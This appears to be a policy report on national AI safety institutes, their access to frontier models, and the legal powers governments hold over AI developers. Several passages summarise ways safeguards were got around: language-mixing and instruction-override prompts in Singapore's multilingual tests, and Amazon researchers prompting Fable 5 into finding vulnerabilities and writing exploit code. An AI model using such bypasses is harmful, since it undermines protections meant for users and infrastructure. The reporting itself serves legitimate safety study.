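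Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In September the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. AISI then proposed a date in the conference recess, when members would be away. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) describes the meeting as central to the committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce. An institute with privileged information can strengthen ministers without doing much to help legislators question them.

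CAISI's evaluations have had less effect on decisions. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department ordered the company to withdraw it in June, and Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer reported that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The evaluation appears to have had little influence on it, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

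### How Britain gained access, and how it can lose it

Although Google DeepMind is the only frontier developer based in Britain, AISI gained access to other companies' models by making itself useful to them. It hired people from their research teams, and it can offer security expertise from GCHQ that a private tester would struggle to match. Companies get a free outside check and can learn of problems before customers or criminals discover them. They may also hope cooperation will make a binding law less likely.

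Britain also started early, so AISI had already tested models and built working relationships with the main developers by the time other governments wanted similar arrangements. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind and has a memorandum with CAISI on sharing research and testing. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

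The extent of this access is less clear. AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold training data and details. Testers who see only the finished model can measure what it does, but they are less likely to learn why or to spot a problem introduced months earlier.

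Britain's position still looked secure in June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both of the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By contrast, IFP found that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

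Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that in September Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. Stan reported that Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations and was working with the US government to widen access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. The British government replied that AISI had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. The institute therefore still had access to some frontier models, but that access depended on each company's choice.

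A company's refusal to give AISI early access harms Britain more when the company also restricts the model's release. If a model is publicly available, AISI can buy access after release and loses only the chance to get problems fixed beforehand. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, so British banks and hospitals might have to defend themselves against attackers using similar tools before their government had measured what the tools could do. A long exclusion could also make it harder for AISI to keep staff, because its job advertisement lists early access to several frontier models as an attraction.

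Washington's reversal in October restored the arrangement but did not change who controls it. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But when asked whether the deal would last, the minister said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, attributes both remarks to a Bloomberg interview.

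CAISI's access is voluntary too. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it review models before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of those agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. In practice, though, a company that offends CAISI also risks offending the government that can restrict its exports, whereas AISI has no comparable power behind it.

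### CAISI's publications since June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, CAISI regularly published assessments of Chinese models. It reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek models in September 2025 and compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American rivals in May 2026. On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the unit as concerns about national security grew, and had told it to stop publishing its findings. A week earlier, an executive order had told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

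Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese systems. He accepted that the National Security Agency had expertise CAISI lacked, and asked only that the two work together and that CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

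There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of where a model succeeds at cyberattacks could help an attacker choose tools. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. But a general ban on publication also hides results that would help hospitals, software firms and smaller governments. Countries with no testers of their own lose the most, because published results may be the only independent evidence they have.

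The halt was not complete, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. Congress nevertheless began asking in August why the public reports had stopped. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had ceased publishing research and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

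By 5 December CAISI was issuing technical guidance again. NIST had published its practices for handling incidents while companies train and test models. It was also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as planning an attack. Both documents help other testers with their methods but do not cover how the newest American models perform, so Budd's request has been met only in part.

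The AI Security Institute (AISI) has continued its output without a similar break. One recent study found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI also publishes persuasion research and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Inspect is one of the few parts of British capacity that other countries can simply copy, because foreign institutes don't need AISI's permission to use it.

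### Independent evaluators and policy institutes

Both governments draw much of their expertise from outside government. In the US, METR in Berkeley measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own. Redwood Research studies how to keep untrustworthy systems under control, and Epoch AI runs benchmarks. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Britain's best-known independent evaluator is Apollo Research, founded in London, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers or users.

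CAISI's funding is small compared with some private grants. Coefficient's support for Redwood averages more than $35 million a year, over twice CAISI's funding even with the loan. Its support for Epoch averages almost $23 million a year. Neither organisation has to wait for Congress to pass a budget or fit its salaries into civil-service grades. But philanthropic grants do not give them access to classified intelligence or official standing with ministers, and private evaluators can lose access to unreleased models as easily as AISI can.

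American policy institutes also do work that a better-staffed government might do itself. IFP, for example, has estimated the cost of CAISI's tasks. The Institute for Law and AI analyses proposed legislation, and RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advise on security. The Institute for Security and Technology has a programme on AI systems that improve themselves. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for that programme, discusses when developers should need stronger safeguards. The Foundation for American Innovation has run an AI policy programme since April 2023 and renamed it "Super Intelligence Policy" in November 2026. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond attributes the change to the speed of recent progress.

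Britain has fewer such organisations, mostly in London. The Centre for the Governance of AI studies frontier regulation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the government on extreme risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute works more on the social effects of AI systems already in use. Fellowships in London and Washington supply both countries' institutes with junior staff.

### Whether Britain leads in public testing and the US in private expertise

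People often describe Britain as leading in public testing and the US in private expertise. There is good evidence for the claim about public testing. AISI has a larger budget and staff than CAISI, and according to Transformer, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Bloomberg, as quoted by Stan, calls AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

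That evidence covers only publicly reported testing. CAISI may have given companies findings that they did not publish, and American security agencies do classified work that never appears in a system card. The US government also sees some models before Britain does. Public records can show that AISI produces more public work, but not which government knows more about the newest models.

According to the September 2025 staff estimate, American organisations employ about twice as many full-time AI safety workers as British ones. But Britain has more relative to its population, with about four per million people compared with 1.6 in the US. Without AISI's staff, the British figure is about three. Many of the remaining workers are at Google DeepMind, so Britain's private expertise depends heavily on one American-owned company.

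## AI safety institutes in other countries

Besides the US and the UK, at least eight countries and the EU have a body that tests AI models, organises tests by others or speaks for the country on AI safety. All except China belong to the International Network, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its founders as institutes and "government mandated offices", so a country could join before it had an institute. Australia, for example, was a founding member in November 2024 but announced its institute a year later.

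| Body | Founded | Parent body | Budget and staff | Main task | Its own tests of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | February 2024 | European Commission | Budget unclear; staff counts range from 50 to over 125 | Applying the EU's AI Act | Joint tests that other institutes designed |
| France (INESIA) | January 2025 | Defence and security secretariat; economy ministry | Unclear | Coordinating existing laboratories | Took part in joint tests |
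| Canada (Canadian AI Safety Institute) | November 2024 | Federal innovation department | C$50 million over five years; staff unclear | Funding research, issuing guidance | Took part in joint tests |
| Japan (J-AISI) | February 2024 | Secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | ¥8.8 billion in supplementary money for fiscal 2025; about 30 staff | Guides and testing tools for companies | Repeated part of a joint test |
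| South Korea (Korean AISI) | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Budget unclear; about 30 staff planned at launch | Evaluation research | AI agents, with Singapore |
| Singapore (Singapore AISI) | May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50 million for its host centre since 2022; no staff figure on its website | Testing in several languages, testing agents | Yes, on released models |
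| Australia (Australian AISI) | Early 2026 | Industry department | A$29.9 million; staff unclear | Testing, advice to regulators | Repeated part of a joint test before the institute opened |
| Kenya | Unclear; Network member since November 2024 | Special Envoy for Technology represents the country | Unclear | Representation, language expertise, test design | None documented |
| China (AI Safety and Development Association) | February 2025 | None; a coalition of institutions | Unclear | Representing Chinese institutions abroad | Left to its members |

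The figures are hard to compare. The September 2025 estimate of AI safety workers counted 50 people at the EU AI Office, while Japan's institute puts the EU office's staff at about 60. The European Commission's figure of more than 125 covers the whole office, which also supports AI research and industry. The South Korean and Australian figures are what those governments planned when they set up their institutes.

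Most published tests by these institutes are of models that anyone can download. Unlike AISI, none of these bodies is known for regularly testing unreleased frontier models.

### Singapore and other institutes that run their own tests

Singapore has the best-documented testing programme of the nine. In May 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, writes the policy and deals with foreign institutes. IMDA and the centre share the technical work, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. The centre's S$50 million grant dates from October 2022 and also pays for work on other "trust technologies", such as safe data sharing between companies.

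The institute specialises in testing models across languages and cultures. Companies check their safeguards mostly in English, but people use the models in Thai, Khmer and dozens of Indian languages. IMDA officials said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards which look robust in English "can quietly fail" when users change language, script or slang. Mixing two languages in one prompt can also bypass them.

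Culture complicates the testing further. Lam Kwok Yan, who heads the Digital Trust Centre, gives the example of asking a model to criticise the monarchy, which is normal in one society and offensive in another. In IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026), Lam recommends first testing whether answers are culturally acceptable in a familiar language, and only then testing other languages. A team that tests both at once may not know which caused a failure.

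*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test of this kind, which Singapore led. The testers started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Partner institutes translated these or corrected machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts in nine languages, including Mandarin, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili.

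Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Staff from the partner institutes then checked those judgments in the languages they knew and overruled the model when they disagreed with it.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though generally within 10 to 15%. The gap also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, for which developers have plenty of training data. Protection was weakest against attempts to override instructions. In five languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automatic check for warnings alone would count such an answer as safe, and Vij and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

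These results are a better guide to method than to the safety of current models. Both models were already far behind the frontier when the report appeared. The figures come from a single run in each language, and most languages had only a few reviewers. Some translations kept English names, so the models received mixed-language prompts rather than natural Malay or Korean requests. However, the prompts are public, and anyone can rerun them with Moonshot, Singapore's free testing software.

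Singapore also involves countries that have no institute in its testing exercises. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 350 people from nine countries test four language models for stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI. In a second challenge in 2026, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested whether AI applications would leak private data. IMDA (2026) lists the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Indonesia's national research agency, Brunei's telecommunications regulator and a Cambodian academy among the partners. Such events give these organisations practice in testing, but do not provide them with a permanent team or computing power.

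South Korea's institute works similarly, inside a large state laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how the South Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether AI agents could complete routine office tasks without leaking sensitive data. In October 2026 about 30 people attended the South Korean institute's first joint technical workshop with Japan's institute. The Korean side presented its methods for attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text, according to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

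The EU AI Office is mainly a regulator, but it also runs tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that in the joint exercises, the Office ran tests that other institutes had designed. Some of the EU's testing ability lies in other agencies, such as the cybersecurity agency that gained access to Mythos 5.

### Japan and other offices that draw on existing laboratories

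Japan's institute, J-AISI, coordinates work that other organisations mostly carry out. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research organisations, according to a J-AISI overview (2026). A council under the Cabinet Office sets policy, a steering committee reviews projects, and a small secretariat does the daily work. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

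This design lets about 30 people, some of them part-time, use research that they could not produce themselves. For example, 48 of the prompts in Singapore's multilingual test came from a dataset by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, one of the five partners. But the design also has several layers of governance, which make it hard for J-AISI to respond quickly. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls the institute a "virtual organization" whose members follow different information policies. Civil-service pay limits also hamper recruitment.

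Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) gave a harsher assessment in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a plan for strengthening the institute. The plan said J-AISI had been unable to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. J-AISI had published a testing tool in September 2025, but according to the Cabinet Office, contractors such as NEC had developed it. J-AISI also had not looked for hidden backdoors in models or for attempts to manipulate users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed the shortage of staff and money, which had left the institute producing little but guides for companies.

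J-AISI had run one test, repeating the Japanese part of the multilingual exercise to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. But Singapore had already chosen the settings and scoring method. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to learn to design tests for dangerous abilities in new models, which requires much more expertise than repeating a finished test.

The government has since allocated ¥8.8 billion to the institute in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, about $59 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses, compared with ¥380 million a year earlier. The new money is for test facilities, computing power, tools for checking Japanese-language answers and research on robots that work alongside people. The sum is about two-thirds of what AISI receives each year, but a supplementary budget is not a yearly commitment. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has asked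 for a stable operating grant and for salaries above civil-service levels.

J-AISI will take longer to recruit staff. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants it to have 200, to match the British institute, while the Cabinet Office plans for 60 within a year and 100 within three. Ministries were to lend 13 officials in 2026. Five would write safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance, three would handle AI security, and most of the others would do administrative or international work. These officials would stay for one or two years, so J-AISI could lose many of them soon after they learned the job.

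The party also says J-AISI urgently needs to become a body that frontier developers commission to evaluate their models before release. Other agencies and companies would help until J-AISI could do the evaluations alone. J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but the published summary does not mention early access to models. It covers only information sharing, joint work on testing tools and exchanges of views.

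France has gone further than Japan to avoid creating a new organisation. INESIA, its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, has no separate legal status. It is a partnership between the national cybersecurity agency, the computer-science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. In 2026 it published advice for evaluators with limited resources. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those reveal a problem.

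The Canadian AI Safety Institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with its American counterpart. It funds outside scientists through the research organisation CIFAR and carries out projects that the government requests, including joint tests with foreign institutes, according to the institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The Logic reported that when the government launched it in November 2024, officials had not decided which risks it would check for or whether it would try to test models before release. Its C$50 million in funding comes to C$10 million a year (roughly US$7 million), less than the American institute's US$10 million. In July 2025 the Canadian institute joined AISI in a fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions.

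Australia's institute is the newest. Before it existed, Australian scientists repeated the Mandarin part of Singapore's multilingual test. The government has since put the institute in its industry department and tasked it with testing advanced systems and advising existing regulators.

### Kenya's place in the International Network

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network, and it joined before it had much of a testing body. Italy and Germany had signed the document that led to the Network and were potential members, but the US secretaries of state and commerce confirmed in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last founding place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that a diplomat, Special Envoy for Technology Philip Thigo, represented Kenya at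 the first meeting.

Kenyan researchers have since done technical work. In the multilingual test, they mainly checked the models' answers in Kiswahili. In a later joint exercise on AI agents, they also built new tasks and tools covering fraud, phishing and impersonation, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. The report on that exercise lists them as co-authors.

Their language skills matter for the results. Vij and colleagues found that models produced more invented or meaningless text in Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi than in languages with more training data. A team without Kiswahili speakers could easily mistake a confused answer for a safe one.

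Adan and colleagues nevertheless use Kenya as their example of "extractive collaboration", in which one partner supplies data or tasks while others control the models, the computing power and the rules of the test. They found no record of Kenya running a model in any joint exercise. They relied on published documents, which they accept don't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. "Extractive" also seems too strong for a partner that checked answers in one exercise and designed tasks in the next. The problem is still serious, because Kenya cannot decide on its own to examine a new model if it depends on another institute to run it.

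The same dependence appears elsewhere in Africa. Adan and colleagues examined 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI in African languages or settings. Organisations outside the continent led four of them. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power or funding never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources.

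A Kenyan bill from 2023 would do little to fill this gap. It would create a professional society for robotics and AI and require licences for the technologies. Critics quoted by Okolo and Raji say it is too narrow and lacks effective enforcement.

### How China organises AI safety work

China spreads AI safety work across regulators, state research bodies, universities and companies. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, oversees rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-generated content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research academy, works on standards and testing. Universities and state-backed laboratories do much of the research on advanced risks, and companies test their own models.

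*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) includes contributors from the academy of China's industry ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab, Peking and Tsinghua universities, and the companies Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. Both the 2024 and 2025 versions of China's official AI Safety Governance Framework cover loss of control as well as more ordinary risks. Chinese officials and researchers are therefore discussing many of the same dangers as the British and American institutes, although no single Chinese institute has the same role.

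The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's closest counterpart to an AI safety institute. Chinese research institutions presented it in Paris at the time of the February 2025 summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the industry ministry's academy. The members keep their own staff, budgets and projects, and the association mainly represents them in discussions with foreigners. It has no authority over companies or regulators.

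A foreign government that wants to work with China on AI safety may therefore not know whom to contact. The association appeared in Paris, but the Chinese partner in Singapore's 2026 testing challenge was Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation outside the government. Another candidate is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which co-led the 2025 report. It is not a national institute, although its abbreviation, "Beijing-AISI", makes it sound like an equivalent of AISI.

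The right contact also depends on the purpose. Shanghai AI Lab can discuss test methods and results, but it also develops models, so its findings are not fully independent. If a foreign government wanted a dangerous Chinese model withdrawn, it would have to approach the Cyberspace Administration or a security ministry, and an agreement with the association would not bind either of them. Many bodies are also involved in Japan, but J-AISI is the country's designated contact for foreign institutes.

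### Large countries without an institute

Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa, which together have about 800 million people, do not have AI safety institutes. In each country, the most closely related work is done by a digital ministry or a data protection authority that usually deals with privacy, online content and the growth of the technology industry.

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' public posts. It let the company resume in August after Meta agreed to inform users and allow them to object. In 2025 the government turned ANPD into a full regulatory agency and provided for 200 specialist positions. A bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would also make ANPD the coordinator of AI regulation.

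These specialists would be a large team compared with those at the institutes above, but their main subject is data protection. The science ministry leads Brazil's AI plan, which sets aside about R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028. About R$103 million of that, less than half a percent, is for regulation and governance. Most of the rest supports business innovation and computing infrastructure.

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs oversees online services and can block them. In January 2026 it blocked Grok, the chatbot from the American company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people. The images were already circulating, so the ministry could act without a testing laboratory. It would need one, or a foreign institute's results, to judge whether a new model could help someone attack a power company. The national research agency, BRIN, could become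 a base for such testing, and gained some experience by taking part in Singapore's challenge. It is unclear how many people in either body work on AI safety.

Nigeria's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the National Information Technology Development Agency, whose National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics mainly supports research, training and start-ups. The House of Representatives combined four AI bills that passed their second reading in December 2024, one of which would create a national institute for AI and robotics. Another would require risk assessments and set penalties, but Okolo and Raji criticise it for lacking technical requirements and for not separating high-risk systems from harmless ones. Officials would have to make those distinctions themselves, and few people in Nigeria have the training to do it.

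South Africa's universities are stronger in this field than its government. Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg helped write the study by Adan and colleagues, and South African organisations led some of the projects it covers. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies is responsible for AI policy, and the Information Regulator enforces the data protection law. In 2022, the department helped two universities start an AI institute for applied research and training, not for testing frontier models. Okolo and Raji listed 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025, including Nigeria and Kenya but not South Africa.

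The African Union's 2024 strategy gives all of these governments a common starting point. It groups the risks of AI into environmental damage, system faults such as bias, wider effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. It also calls for investment in infrastructure and skills. But the strategy is not binding, and each country has to provide its own money and staff to carry it out.

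## Which governments can compel AI developers to act

A government can compel a developer only if the law lets it give an order and punish refusal. CAISI has expert testers, but Transformer notes that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to listen to them. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make two frontier models unavailable to all users.

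| Legal power | Who holds it | Use on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or testing before release | China by law; the US in practice | Chinese chatbots; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| Duties to report and disclose | EU, South Korea, China, California; New York from 2027 | Companies file and publish reports; no well-known penalty |
| Export controls | Mainly the US | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Consumer and liability law | Regulators and courts in most countries | US subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI; a lawsuit against OpenAI |
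| Conditions of market entry | Any government able to block a service | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023; Grok in Indonesia, 2026 |
| Public procurement | Large buyers, above all the US government | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |

### Approval and testing before release

China has the clearest legal approval system. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before opening it to the mainland public. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard, each company should keep at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. Officials can therefore stop a chatbot from Alibaba or Moonshot, but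 they learn little from the test about loss of control. The rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public.

US federal law has no such requirement. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes developers' cooperation voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the main role to the National Security Agency, whose director uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

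According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary arrangement could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the problem. Making the arrangement compulsory would have required legal authority from an existing or new statute, and Just Security expected the courts to block any permit system without such authority.

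Britain is good at testing frontier AI but has no statute specific to it. Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the planned bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body. The institute warned that experts disagreed about which risks to address and how to evaluate future systems, which made it hard to say what a law should require. Ministers also had diplomatic reasons to wait, since a British law would mainly affect American companies. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, now wants to agree international principles before introducing a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

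Voluntary access had worked well enough to make a law seem less urgent. When the US government asked American companies in June to withhold models from AISI, Britain had no law requiring them to provide access. A statute could have made early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not have helped with models that companies did not offer there.

### Duties to report and disclose

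The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of these laws. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the models (including by trying to defeat their safeguards), reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

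The Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require access for that purpose, including to source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

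The amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 mainly postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, and left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. There is no well-known case yet of the Commission fining a frontier developer under the Act. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, though Meta refused.

South Korea has less weight than the US or Europe, but its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes legal duties on AI developers. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea whom officials can serve with orders. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines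 for at least the first year. That amount is negligible for a frontier developer, so compliance depends more on companies' wish to stay on good terms with Korean officials.

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. The labels help readers and platforms recognise synthetic content, but officials cannot use them to find out what a model can do.

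In the US, the main disclosure duties come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 with these two among "recent and pending" state laws.

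Trump has tried to discourage such laws, including through the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers too burdensome and raised the possibility of using federal funding to pressure states (高, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's duties still apply.

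### Export controls and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after Trump signed Order 14409, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

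Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied both inside and outside the US, and it covered foreign employees of Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

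A second letter on 26 June allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some trusted partners, including their foreign employees. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to models, staff to work alongside its evaluators and computing power for testing. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

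Anthropic disputes that the technique revealed any new danger. It found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the demonstration. It also reports that CAISI's testers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the government had not given Anthropic a detailed written case when the company shut the models down.

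The letter's legal basis was new and uncertain. Commerce cited both its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner.

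Commerce also had to treat use of a model over the internet as an export, although the user never obtains the model's parameters or source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

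Commerce could reply that a rival can train an imitation of a model by asking it enough questions (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because giving a foreigner in the US a program's executable code does not count as an export under the rules, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may have nothing left to decide.

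### Whether the US now licenses frontier models

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request and had told officials who they were. No law required it to do either. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress uses this sequence to argue that the US has a licensing system in all but name. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, and its treatment of Anthropic warns other companies of what may happen if they refuse. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already reached much the same conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

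The White House completed the voluntary framework in August and showed it to companies, but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to AISI. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for the standards it uses. The group Protect Democracy sued to obtain information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

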